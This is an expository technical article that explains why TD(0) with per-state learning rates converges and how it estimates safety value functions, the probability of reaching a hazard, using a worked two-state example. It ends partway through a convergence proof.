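# Convergence of TD(0) with Per-State Learning Rates, and Its Use in Estimating Safety Value Functions

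## Values, temporal-difference learning and the two learning-rate conditions

TD(0) is a temporal-difference (TD) rule for estimating the long-run cost of following a fixed way of acting. It uses only observed steps of the process, each consisting of the state the process left, the state it entered, and the cost of the step. Richard Sutton introduced the wider family of such rules in the 1980s, and they are now a basic tool of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions.

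The probability of an accident is also a long-run quantity, so engineers have begun to use temporal-difference rules to estimate how likely a robot or other controlled system is to enter a dangerous state. A convergence theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, these estimates approach the true values with probability one. Two of the assumptions restrict the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Both come from a procedure for noisy experiments that Robbins and Monro set out in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951).

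### A fixed policy and its values

Consider a system with finitely many states and actions. When it is in state i and takes action u, it moves to state j with probability p(i, u, j), whatever happened earlier. A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(i, u) of each action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the actions average out. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, write the probability of moving from i to j under the policy as

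p_π(i, j) = Σ_u π(i, u) · p(i, u, j).

The states and these probabilities form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. Suppose a robot in some state moves fast half the time and slowly half the time, and moving fast leads to a collision with probability 0.3 and moving slowly with probability 0.1. The chain then goes from that state to a collision with probability 0.2.

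The value function V gives the expected cumulative cost from each state when the system follows the policy:

V(x) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … | the process starts in x].

Here c₀, c₁, c₂, … are the costs of successive steps, and E denotes the expected value. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a cost k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away counts for about a third of its size. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the sum stays finite only if the costs eventually stop, as they do when every run ends.

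Splitting off the first cost gives the Bellman equation. Everything after the first step is the value of the state the process has just entered, discounted once, so

V(x) = c(x) + γ Σ_y p_π(x, y) V(y),

where c(x) is the expected cost of one step from x. There is one such equation for each state, and together they form a linear system with as many unknowns as equations.

### An example with two states

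The running example is a small chain. From state A, the process goes to state B or to the goal, with probability 0.5 each. From B, it goes to the hazard with probability 0.2, back to A with probability 0.4, and to the goal with probability 0.4. A run, or episode, ends at the hazard or the goal.

The quantity of interest is the safety function S(x), the probability, from state x under the given policy, of entering a forbidden state before a target state. As Wisniewski and Bujorianu show, it solves a linear system much like the Bellman equation. Its value is 1 on forbidden states and 0 on target states, and everywhere else it equals the average of its values at the possible next states. For the example this gives

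S(A) = 0.5 · S(B) + 0.5 · 0
S(B) = 0.2 · 1 + 0.4 · S(A) + 0.4 · 0.

Substituting the equation for A into the equation for B gives S(B) = 0.2 + 0.2 · S(B), so S(B) = 0.25 and S(A) = 0.125. Wisniewski and Bujorianu call a system p-safe when its safety function is at most p in every state that is neither forbidden nor a target. The policy in the example is therefore 0.25-safe but not 0.2-safe. The safety function is twice as large at B as at A, whereas a worst-case analysis would not distinguish the two states, since a sufficiently unlucky run reaches the hazard from either.

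Repeated substitution also leads to the solution. Starting from zero for both states and putting the current values into the right-hand sides gives 0 and 0.2 for A and B after one round, 0.1 and 0.2 after two, and 0.124 and 0.248 after six. Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove that this iteration converges from any starting point if the process cannot stay among the non-terminal states forever. The example meets this condition because a round trip from A to B and back has probability 0.2, so the probability of n round trips in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

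Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, rely on the same assumption. They estimate the complementary quantity, the probability of reaching a target before violating a constraint, which in the example is 0.875 from A and 0.75 from B. They note that the undiscounted equation might have several solutions if the system could remain indefinitely in some region. For instance, if the example also had a state C that leads only to itself, its equation would be S(C) = S(C), which any number satisfies, although the true probability of reaching the hazard from C is zero.

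A discount factor below 1 would remove the ambiguity, but it would also change the quantity being estimated. If the step into the hazard counts as 1 and γ = 0.9, the solution for the example falls from 0.125 to about 0.107 in A and from 0.25 to about 0.239 in B. Fontanari and colleagues make this point about SQRL, an earlier method for estimating the risk of failure. Its discount factor gives near-term failures more weight, so it estimates a discounted risk rather than the probability of failing.

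### The TD(0) update

Solving the equations and iterating them both require the transition probabilities. The iteration is a form of dynamic programming. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), dynamic programming averages over all possible next states and updates every state in each round, whereas reinforcement learning uses sampled transitions and updates only the current state. Reinforcement learning is therefore practical when a simulator is available but a formula for the transition probabilities is not. Fontanari and colleagues, for instance, treat a simulated hopping robot as a black box from which they can only draw transitions.

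TD(0) keeps a table of estimates, one per state. After the process moves from x_t to x_{t+1} at a cost of c_t, the rule changes the entry for x_t:

V_{t+1}(x_t) = V_t(x_t) + α_t(x_t) · [c_t + γV_t(x_{t+1}) − V_t(x_t)].

V_t is the table before the update. The TD target, c_t + γV_t(x_{t+1}), is the observed cost plus the discounted current estimate for the next state. The square bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α_t(x), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference by which the estimate for x moves. A rate of 1 replaces the old estimate with the target. α_t(x) is zero for every state except the one just left, so the other entries don't change.

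We can estimate the example's safety function with γ = 1, a cost of 1 for a step into the hazard and 0 for any other step, and the estimates for the two terminal states held at zero. The next section gives the general form of this conversion from a risk to a cost. The estimates for A and B start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5 throughout. Suppose the first episode runs A, B, hazard and the second runs A, B, goal.

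| Episode | Step | TD target | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B to hazard | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A to B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B to goal | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The estimate for A did not change in the first episode, which ended at the hazard. It rose in the second, which ended at the goal, because the first episode had raised the estimate for B and the step from A to B passed half of that increase back to A. A rule that waited for the end of each episode and used its outcome would have raised the estimate for A to 0.5 after the first episode. Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *TD(λ) Converges with Probability 1*, describe the key insight of temporal-difference learning as the requirement that estimates from successive states be consistent with one another. The drawback is that early in learning, the estimate for the next state may be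 far off. When the second episode left A, the estimate for B was twice its true value.

After two episodes the estimate for B happens to be exactly right, at 0.25, but it will not stay there. If the next visit to B leads to the hazard, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the estimate to 0.625.

### The Robbins–Monro procedure

Robbins and Monro were concerned with experiments. An experimenter can set a level x and observe a response whose expected value M(x) rises with x, but the function M is unknown and each observation is noisy. The aim is to find the level θ at which M(θ) equals a chosen number m. One of their applications is the testing of doses. The experimenter wants the dose to which a given fraction of subjects respond, and learns from each trial only whether the subject responded (y = 1) or did not (y = 0). Their rule for choosing the next level is

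x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(m − y_n),

where a_n is a positive step size, the counterpart of the learning rate. With m = 0.5, every response lowers the next dose by half of a_n and every failure to respond raises it by the same amount.

The step sizes must satisfy two conditions:

Σ a_n = ∞ and Σ a_n² < ∞.

The infinite sum of the learning rates allows the estimate to move any distance, so it can recover from a bad starting point. The finite sum of their squares makes the effect of the noise die out.

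Both roles are visible in the proof. Let b_n be the expected squared distance between x_n and θ. Robbins and Monro show that one step changes it according to

b_{n+1} = b_n − 2a_n d_n + a_n² e_n.

The term d_n measures the average pull towards θ and is never negative, because M(x) lies above m to the right of θ and below it to the left. The term e_n is the mean squared deviation of the observations from m, and it stays below a fixed bound because the proof assumes bounded responses. The total noise is therefore at most that bound times Σ a_n², which is finite. If the distance did not shrink to zero, the pull terms would add up to infinity because the step sizes do, and b_n would eventually become negative, which is impossible for a squared distance. In the original paper, the condition Σ a_n = ∞ takes the form Σ a_n/(a₁ + … + a_{n−1}) = ∞, which holds for exactly the same sequences. The proof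 also assumes that M is nondecreasing and has a positive slope at θ.

The most familiar case is the estimation of an average. Let y₁, y₂, … be independent observations with mean μ, and update a running estimate by v_n = v_{n−1} + a_n(y_n − v_{n−1}). If a_n = 1/n, this becomes

v_n = [(n − 1)v_{n−1} + y_n] / n,

which is the ordinary sample mean of the first n observations. The outcomes 1, 0, 0, 1 give the estimates 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The first step has size 1 and wipes out the initial guess. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, while the sum of the squares is π²/6, and Robbins and Monro accordingly call any sequence that satisfies their conditions one "of type 1/n".

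If the step sizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they violate the condition that their sum be infinite, and about 29 per cent of the initial guess remains in the estimate however many observations follow. If the step size stays at 0.5, it violates the condition that the sum of the squares be finite. In the A–B chain, each step from B into the hazard then moves the estimate for B halfway to 1, which leaves it at 0.5 or more. Over an unlimited series of episodes this happens infinitely often, so the estimate keeps returning to at least twice the true value.

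TD(0) has the same structure with one unknown per state. It seeks a table of values for which the expected gap between TD target and estimate is zero in every state, and a table with that property is a solution of the Bellman equation. The conditions accordingly apply state by state:

Σ_t α_t(x) = ∞ and Σ_t α_t(x)² < ∞ for every state x.

Because α_t(x) is zero whenever x is not the state just left, the infinite sum implies that the process leaves each state infinitely often. Robbins and Monro's theorem does not cover TD(0), so convergence needed separate proofs. In their setting, an experimenter chooses where to take noisy readings of a single fixed function, whereas in TD(0) the process determines the next state and the target contains another estimate, which may be wrong. At the start of the example, the target for A is always 0, although the true value is 0.125.

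### Kinds of convergence

Sutton published the first theorem about temporal-difference learning in 1988. It showed that the mean of the estimates, taken over all possible runs, converges to the correct values. Dayan and Sejnowski call this "a very weak criterion" and give a simple example. Independent draws from one distribution have the same mean at every step, so their mean converges trivially, but the draws themselves never settle. In the A–B chain, the same would happen if every episode started in B and the current estimate were the outcome of the latest episode alone, 1 for the hazard and 0 for the goal. The estimate would have the correct mean of 0.25 at every step, but it would always be either 0 or 1, and its expected absolute error would stay at 0.375.

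Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared error of their procedure goes to zero, which is stronger than convergence of the mean. It implies convergence in probability, meaning that for any tolerance, the probability that the estimate at step n misses by more than the tolerance goes to zero as n grows. Errors can still continue forever under this kind of convergence. For example, an estimate could be wrong by 1 with probability 1/n at step n, independently of all other steps, and otherwise exact. The probability of an error and the expected squared error are both 1/n, so both go to zero. But the probabilities 1/n have an infinite sum, so with probability one the errors never stop, though they become rarer.

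Convergence with probability one, or almost sure convergence, excludes this because it means that the set of runs on which the estimates fail to converge has probability zero. Blum (1954), in *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one*, established it for the Robbins–Monro procedure three years after the original paper, and Dayan and Sejnowski sought an equally strong result for temporal-difference learning. Vidyasagar (2025), in *Stochastic Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization and Reinforcement Learning*, prefers it for a practical reason. An iterative algorithm produces one sequence of estimates, so its user wants to know whether almost every such sequence reaches the right limit. Someone who estimates the risk of a robot's policy usually has a single learning run rather than an average over many.

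## How a risk becomes an expected cumulative cost

TD(0) estimates expected sums of costs, whereas the safety function is a probability. An expected sum of costs equals this probability if each step into a forbidden state costs 1, every other step costs 0, and the run stops when it first reaches a forbidden or target state. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it ends in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so without discounting, the expected total cost from x is the probability of entering a forbidden state before a target state. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use this argument to treat the probability of ever meeting an unsafe state as an ordinary value function with γ = 1.

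### Known probabilities and observed costs

Let τ be the number of steps until the run stops. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023), in *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, state the result as

S(x) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{τ−1} | the process starts in x],

where c_t is 1 if the state x_{t+1} is forbidden and 0 otherwise. They derive it from a version that uses known transition probabilities. Let κ(x) be the probability, under the policy, that the next step from x enters a forbidden state. Then

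S(x) = E[κ(x₀) + κ(x₁) + … + κ(x_{τ−1}) | the process starts in x].

Wisniewski and Bujorianu reach this second formula by counting visits. If G(x, y) is the expected number of times a run from x visits y before stopping, then S(x) is the sum of G(x, y) · κ(y) over all non-terminal states y. In the A–B chain, only B can lead directly to the hazard, and κ(B) = 0.2. A run from B visits B 1.25 times on average, counting the start, and a run from A visits B 0.625 times. Multiplying by 0.2 gives S(B) = 0.25 and S(A) = 0.125, the values found earlier.

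The two formulas have the same expected total because κ(x_t) is the expected observed cost of each step from x_t. That step costs 1 with probability κ(x_t) and 0 otherwise, whatever happened before. The totals for a single run can differ. A run that goes B, A, B, goal has an observed total of 0, but its κ total is 0.4, or 0.2 for each visit to B. The average κ total over runs is a probability, but the total for a single run need not be, since a run with six visits to B would have a κ total of 1.2.

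For TD(0), the choice between the two versions of the cost depends on what the learner knows. The κ version requires the probability of entering a forbidden state from every state that borders one, while the observed version requires only that a person or sensor can recognise a forbidden state on arrival. Mazumdar and colleagues assume no knowledge of the transition probabilities, so they use the observed cost in the undiscounted TD(0) update. As in the two-episode example, the table holds 0 for the terminal states, including the forbidden ones, even though the safety function equals 1 there. The cost of the last step already accounts for the failure, so adding a terminal value of 1 would double every estimate. Fontanari and colleagues do the opposite for the probability of success, giving steps no reward and target states the value 1.

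### Why every run has to end

Mazumdar and colleagues assume that τ is finite with probability one. This assumption matters for the equation that TD(0) has to solve. The formula for the observed cost doesn't strictly need it, since a run that continues forever without entering a forbidden state has zero cost and doesn't count as a failure.

State C leads only to itself, and each step from it has cost 0, so any number satisfies its equation. The bracket in the update is 0 + S_t(C) − S_t(C) = 0. The estimate for C therefore stays at its initial value, such as 0.5, whatever the learning rate and however long the process stays in C.

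The error can spread to other states. Suppose that B leads to the goal with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.2, where before it led to the goal with probability 0.4. The true risks are still 0.25 from B and 0.125 from A, because C is as harmless as the goal. With a guess of 0.5 for C, however, the equation for B becomes

S(B) = 0.2 + 0.4 · S(A) + 0.2 · 0.5,

and the solution is 0.375 for B and 0.1875 for A. With a guess of 1 it is 0.5 and 0.25, twice the true risks. Further data cannot correct these numbers. There is also a practical problem, because a run that enters C never returns to A or B. Unless someone cuts the run off and starts another, the other states receive no more updates and their learning rates cannot sum to infinity.

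Researchers who verify probabilistic systems know this ambiguity well. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) points out that the equation for the probability of reaching a set generally has several solutions, of which the true probabilities are the smallest. For Markov chains, *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) makes the solution unique by fixing the value at zero in every state that cannot reach the set. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner that only observes samples does not know that.

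In a table, starting every estimate at zero keeps the estimates correct in any region from which the hazard is unreachable, because every TD target there is also zero. The algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues starts from arbitrary values, which is harmless only because they assume that termination is certain. A neural network's starting values are harder to control, and an update for one state changes the estimates for others. When Fontanari and colleagues removed the target set from their neural version, the network classified every state as unsafe, which also solves the equation when there are no target states with fixed values. Certain termination can also replace discounting in the convergence proofs.

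### What discounting does to a risk

Discounting removes the need to assume that termination is certain. The equation for C becomes S(C) = γS(C), whose only solution is zero when γ < 1, and each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.95, so the error shrinks by 5 per cent per visit. For tasks stated in temporal logic, *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) proves that the value function is the equation's unique solution if and only if either γ < 1, or γ = 1 and the solution is zero in every closed region where the task fails. These regions are the counterpart of state C.

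The price is the bias already seen in the example. With γ = 0.9 and no discount on the transition that incurs the cost, the equations of the original example are

S(A) = 0.9 · 0.5 · S(B)
S(B) = 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.4 · S(A).

Their solution is about 0.239 for B and 0.107 for A, which is about 5 per cent below the true probability at B and 14 per cent below it at A. A run that fails on its nth step contributes γⁿ⁻¹ to the average instead of 1. The error is larger at A because no run from A can fail before its second step, while four fifths of the failures from B happen on the first step and keep their full weight.

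The gap widens with distance from the failure. Suppose a corridor of 20 states, each leading to the next with certainty, comes before A. The probability of failure from the start of the corridor is still 0.125, but the discounted value is 0.107 · 0.9²⁰, or about 0.013. A discount factor of 0.99 raises this to about 0.10, but the value falls below 0.001 if the corridor has 500 states. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect "discount-induced attenuation" and argue that no choice of γ alone eliminates it in long tasks. To offset it, they introduce a compensation factor equal to the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal.

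Whether the bias is dangerous depends on what the estimate measures. Pan and colleagues estimate the probability of reaching a goal safely. Discounting makes this estimate too low, so a policy that meets a required success probability with discounting also meets it without discounting. Discounting a failure probability also makes it too low, which understates the risk. Together, the two estimates bound the true risk of failure from above and below. For state A, the discounted probability of failure is 0.107 and the discounted probability of success is about 0.811, so the true risk lies between 0.107 and 1 − 0.811 = 0.189.

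Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) introduced SQRL, whose risk estimates have this bias, in *Learning to be Safe*. They designed it to carry what an agent learns about danger from one task to another. Its safety critic, a learned function of state and action, estimates the risk of each action, and SQRL rejects actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. They write that the critic estimates the true probability of failing, but their definition multiplies a failure k steps ahead by γᵏ, so their safety lemma bounds only the discounted probability. They discount to limit how far back in time the signal from a failure travels.

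Some discount factors are very low. Thomas and colleagues compared their method with safety critics, for which they tuned the discount factor among 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the risk threshold among 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For a simulated hopping robot, they chose 0.6 and 0.3. With these values, an action after which a fall is certain in exactly three steps scores 0.6³ = 0.216 under SQRL's definition and passes because it is below the threshold. The threshold is therefore a tuning parameter rather than a tolerance for a 30 per cent chance of a fall.

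Discounting can still be reasonable, because many systems need only a short warning to act in time. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, the driver of a car approaching a pedestrian never needs to look further ahead than the time the car takes to stop, since any later collision is still avoidable. Their theory assumes that every state from which a violation is unavoidable leads to one within a fixed number of steps. Where this holds and a policy can still correct course, the risk over the next few steps may be the more useful quantity for choosing actions.

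A discounted risk also has an exact meaning as a probability. If the run ends harmlessly with probability 1 − γ after every step, the discounted value is the ordinary probability of failing before this random cut-off. For γ = 0.9, the cut-off allows ten steps on average. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the same correspondence to equate discounted sums with sums over a random number of steps. An engineer whose missions last about ten steps and end unpredictably could therefore read the value of 0.239 for B as the probability of failure during a mission. For a robot that must cross the corridor, 0.239 is not the probability of failing on the way.

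### What a limit on each quantity means

If every run is certain to end in either the goal or failure, the probability of reaching the goal safely is one minus the probability of failure. This doesn't hold in the variant with state C, where a run from B fails with probability 0.25, reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and gets stuck with probability 0.25. A limit on the failure probability treats a robot that is stuck forever as safe, whereas a required success probability counts it against the policy. In tasks without a goal, a risk of 0.001 at every step makes eventual failure certain, so the undiscounted failure probability is 1 for every policy with such a risk. Fontanari and colleagues give this as a reason for including a target set.

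Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning limits a cost rather than a probability. It usually models the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a system with states, actions and transition probabilities, like the one defined at the outset. The constrained form has a cost as well as a reward, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cumulative cost is at most d. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) assigns a cost of 1 to each violation, discounts later costs, and illustrates its method with d = 25. Its safety critic estimates the future cost, and the method adds the cost already incurred before comparing the total with d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sums the costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting, and requires every policy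 used during learning to respect the limit.

In this model a run usually continues after a violation, so costs can accumulate. Suppose a step into the hazard in the A–B chain costs 1 and returns the process to A. The probability of at least one violation is unchanged, but the expected number of violations rises to about 0.286 from B and 0.143 from A. Discounting with γ = 0.9 lowers these figures to 0.264 and 0.119. The discounted figure is above the probability of a violation from B but below it from A, because repetition raises the expected cost and discounting lowers it.

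| Quantity | From A | From B | What a limit on it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failing before the goal | 0.125 | 0.25 | The share of runs that fail |
| Discounted failure risk, γ = 0.9 | 0.107 | 0.239 | The share that fail before a random cut-off |
| Expected discounted cost, γ = 0.9, when runs continue after a violation | 0.119 | 0.264 | The average number of violations, with later ones counting less |
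| Probability of reaching the goal safely | 0.875 | 0.75 | The share of runs that complete the task (a minimum) |

A limit on expected cost can still guarantee a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) counts each step spent in an unsafe state as a cost. If the expected number of such steps per run is at most δ, then the probability of entering an unsafe state during a run is also at most δ. The converse does not hold, because a run can include many unsafe steps. A policy that enters the unsafe region in 1 per cent of runs, but stays there for 50 steps each time, meets a limit of 0.01 on the probability but has an expected count of 0.5, so the same limit on the expected count would exclude it. For this reason, Mestres and colleagues describe the two kinds of constraint as "not equivalent".

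They also calculate what discounting does to the guarantee. For runs of N steps, they spread the allowance δ evenly over the steps and discount it along with the costs. The probability of a violation is then at most δ multiplied by

(1 − γᴺ) / (N(1 − γ)γᴺ⁻¹).

With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 1.7 for 100 steps and about 30 for 500. A constraint meant to hold the risk to 1 per cent therefore guarantees only that the risk is at most about 1.7 per cent over 100 steps and 30 per cent over 500. Dividing the constraint's limit by the factor restores the 1 per cent guarantee but makes the constraint stricter. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless used discounted costs in their experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone, because these performed better than constraining the probability directly. The direct constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse.

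Averages can hide failures in other ways. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* considers a limit on the probability of being in a safe state, averaged over the steps of a run, and notes that such a limit is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If a policy leaves the safe set for one step in every 100-step run, the average is 0.99, yet every run contains a violation. Averaging over starting states has a similar effect. If nine runs in ten start in A and the rest in B, the overall failure probability in the example is 0.1375, which would satisfy a limit of 0.2 even though B has a risk of 0.25. The p-safe condition excludes this because it applies to each state separately.

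### Single runs and worst cases

None of these limits bounds the cost of a single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example where moving left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and moving right brings neither. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy moves left exactly five times. If expected damage must be at most 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 at each step until it first moves right. Both policies cause 5 units of damage on average, but with the second, about a third of runs exceed 5 units and roughly one in fifteen reaches 15 or more.

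A limit on expected cost only weakly constrains individual runs. When costs cannot be negative, at most one run in k can reach k times the limit, so a limit of 25 allows half of all runs to reach a cost of 50. If the cost is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of failure, which determines the whole distribution but not which runs fail. A failure probability of 0.01 per run gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter formulation that requires the cumulative cost to stay within the limit with probability one.

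Worst-case reachability is stricter still about disturbances, because it requires the system to stay safe under every disturbance within a known bound, however unlikely. Fontanari and colleagues compare this method with their probabilistic estimate on a system whose state is a single number. The control input can be at most 1 in size, while the random disturbance has a typical size of 1 and can reach 4. If the disturbance always takes its worst value, the system cannot reach the target from any state outside it, so the worst-case method rejects all of those states. The probabilistic estimate gives many of them a high chance of success.

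The worst-case result holds for every run if the disturbances stay within the bound. A normally distributed disturbance has no such bound, so the method does not apply to it. A probability can be estimated without a bound, but it applies to the system in use only if the disturbances follow the same distribution as they did during learning.

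## The proofs that TD(0) converges with probability one

If each step into a forbidden state has a cost of 1, the safety function is an ordinary value function, so theorems about TD(0) apply to it directly. The proofs that TD(0) converges with probability one when each state has its own learning rate date from 1993 and 1994. Earlier results were weaker because they concerned the average over many runs, required learning rates fixed in advance, or required all states to share one rate.

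### Early results

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proved that the expected predictions of TD(0) converge with a constant learning rate. The theorem assumes that every episode ends, that the process can reach every non-terminal state from its starting states, and that the learning rate is below a threshold that depends on the chain. The algorithm updates the table only at the end of each episode, using the sum of the corrections from all its steps.

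Because the table stays fixed during an episode, the expected corrections are easy to calculate. If every episode of the A–B chain starts in A, an average episode visits A 1.25 times and B 0.625 times. Let e_A and e_B be the errors of the mean estimates. One episode changes them to

e_A − 1.25α(e_A − 0.5e_B) and e_B − 0.625α(e_B − 0.4e_A).

With α = 0.5, repeating this step eventually shrinks both errors by about 22 per cent per episode. For this chain, the errors also shrink to zero with any other constant rate up to 1. Only the estimates averaged over runs converge in this way. In a single run with a constant rate, the estimates keep jumping after each failure, as shown earlier.

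Peter Dayan extended Sutton's theorem to TD(λ) in *The Convergence of TD(λ) for General λ* (1992). TD(λ) is a family of rules in which the number λ controls how far each correction reaches back to earlier states. TD(0) corrects only the state just left. Dayan also observed that TD(0) is a special case of Q-learning, a rule that Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. Q-learning keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action, and its target uses the lowest estimated cost among the actions available in the next state. If each state offers only one action, the update is the same as TD(0). Evaluating a fixed policy always has this form, because the probabilities p_π(x, y) already average over the actions. Watkins and Dayan had proved that Q-learning converges with probability one, so TD(0) does too.

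Their proof implicitly treats the learning rates as fixed in advance, as Tsitsiklis (1994) pointed out in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*. In TD(0), α_t(x) is zero unless the process is leaving x at step t, so the rates are random whenever the process itself determines which state comes next. The proof therefore covers updates made on a preset schedule, but not learning from real runs, where the robot's path determines which states are updated.

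Dayan and Sejnowski proved convergence with probability one for every λ, using a general theorem by Kushner and Clark that compares the estimates with the solution of a differential equation. Their proof has two restrictions. All states share a single learning rate α_n in the nth episode, and if an estimate is outside the range from −B to B after an episode, the learner moves it to the nearest end of the range. The true values must lie inside this range, so any B above 1 is large enough for probabilities. The shared rate is a greater limitation, because it keeps shrinking between visits to a rarely visited state. If the process visits a state in one episode out of a hundred and α_n = 1/n, the rate at the state's tenth visit is about 1/1000.

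### A separate rate for each state

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, replaced the shared rate with α_n(i), a rate for state i in episode n. For TD(0), their rule is

V_{n+1}(i) = V_n(i) + α_n(i) · Σ [c_t + γV_n(i_{t+1}) − V_n(i)],

where the sum runs over the steps t at which episode n leaves state i. The theorem makes these assumptions:

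- The chain has finitely many states, and every episode reaches a cost-free terminal state with probability one.
- The starting states leave no state inaccessible.
- The costs have finite variance.
- For every state i, Σ_n α_n(i) = ∞ and Σ_n α_n(i)² < ∞, uniformly with probability one.
- The discount factor γ and the parameter λ lie between 0 and 1, and their product is less than 1.

The estimates then converge to the true values with probability one. For TD(0), λ is zero, so the product γλ is also zero and γ = 1 is allowed. The theorem assumes that episodes are certain to end, even with discounting, because its proof uses this to bound how often an episode visits a state, and so to bound the variance of the episode's total correction. Their theorem on Q-learning assumes certain termination only when γ = 1. The assumption about the costs always holds for a safety function, because a cost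 that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Whether the assumption about accessible states holds depends on the data. If every test run of a robot starts on level ground and never reaches the stairs, the estimates for the stairs keep their initial values.

Jaakkola and colleagues also treat the more common form of learning, in which the table changes after every step. They show that the difference between updating after each step and updating after each episode vanishes as the rates shrink. The shorter conference version, *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, adds a condition for this case that, within an episode, the ratio of each rate to the largest rate for the same state must approach 1. TD(0) does not need this condition, because it is Q-learning with one action and the theorem on Q-learning covers updates after every step without it.

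Taken literally, however, "uniformly" means that for any level there is some fixed number of steps by which the rates for B have added up to that level with probability one. If α_t(B) is zero whenever the process is in another state, no such number exists, because however many episodes have run, there is a small chance that all of them missed B. The rule for whole episodes avoids this problem, since α_n(i) can be set to 1/n whether or not episode n visits i. For updates after every step, Tsitsiklis's assumptions fit better.

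### The assumptions of Tsitsiklis

Tsitsiklis considers a general procedure for solving equations of the form V = F(V), where F turns one table of numbers into another. For TD(0), F gives the expected TD target in each state:

F_x(V) = c(x) + γ Σ_y p_π(x, y) V(y).

The true value function solves this equation, the Bellman equation. The learner observes only a target equal to F_x(V) plus random noise.

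A learning rate may depend on everything that has happened so far, including which state the process is in, but not on noise still to come. This permits rates based on visit counts. It rules out a rate that depends on where the current step leads, and the following case shows why. Suppose that an engineer wants the learner to take failures more seriously, and doubles the learning rate whenever a step enters the hazard. Both Robbins–Monro sums still behave as they should. The three possible steps from B, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, now have equal weight, so the estimates converge to the solution of

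S(B) = (1 + S(A) + 0) / 3 and S(A) = 0.5 · S(B),

which is 0.4 for B and 0.2 for A. Each is 60 per cent too high, and more data will not correct it.

The noise must have mean zero given the past. Its variance may grow with the size of the estimates, but no faster than the square of the largest estimate so far. TD(0) satisfies both conditions if the process is a Markov chain and the costs have finite variance. Given the current state, the next state is drawn from p_π independently of the past, so the average target equals F_x(V).

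Each learning rate lies between 0 and 1. For every state, the rates must sum to infinity with probability one, and their squares must sum to less than some constant C that is the same for all runs. If the rate at the nth visit to a state is 1/n, the sum of the squares is at most π²/6 on every run.

Tsitsiklis assumes that F is either a contraction towards the true values or monotone. If F is a contraction, applying it to any table reduces the largest error by at least a fixed percentage, which guarantees that the estimates stay bounded. If F is monotone, raising an entry of the table never lowers any expected target. In this case the theorem also assumes that the estimates stay bounded, that F is continuous and has exactly one fixed point, and that adding a constant to every entry changes no expected target by more than that constant.

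A further assumption is that when several processors share the table and work with outdated entries, each processor eventually discards old information. A single learner that always reads the current table satisfies this automatically.

### The proof for TD(0) with discounting

Let w_t be the noise at step t, that is, the observed target minus its expected value. The TD(0) update then reads

V_{t+1}(x) = (1 − α_t(x)) · V_t(x) + α_t(x) · [F_x(V_t) + w_t]

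for the state x just left. The term F_x(V_t) pulls the estimate towards the truth, while w_t disturbs it. In the undiscounted A–B chain, suppose that the table already holds the true values. A step from B then has a target of 1, 0.125 or 0, and the expected target is 0.25. The noise is therefore 0.75 with probability 0.2, and −0.125 or −0.25 with probability 0.4 each. Its variance is about 0.144.

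With γ < 1, F is a contraction. If every entry of a table is within d of its correct value, then every expected target is within γd of its correct value, because the target contains an average of the entries multiplied by γ. The rest of the argument would be short if F were observable, but every update also adds noise.

**The averaged noise vanishes.** Define a second table W that starts at zero and collects only the noise:

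W_{t+1}(x) = (1 − α_t(x)) · W_t(x) + α_t(x) · w_t.

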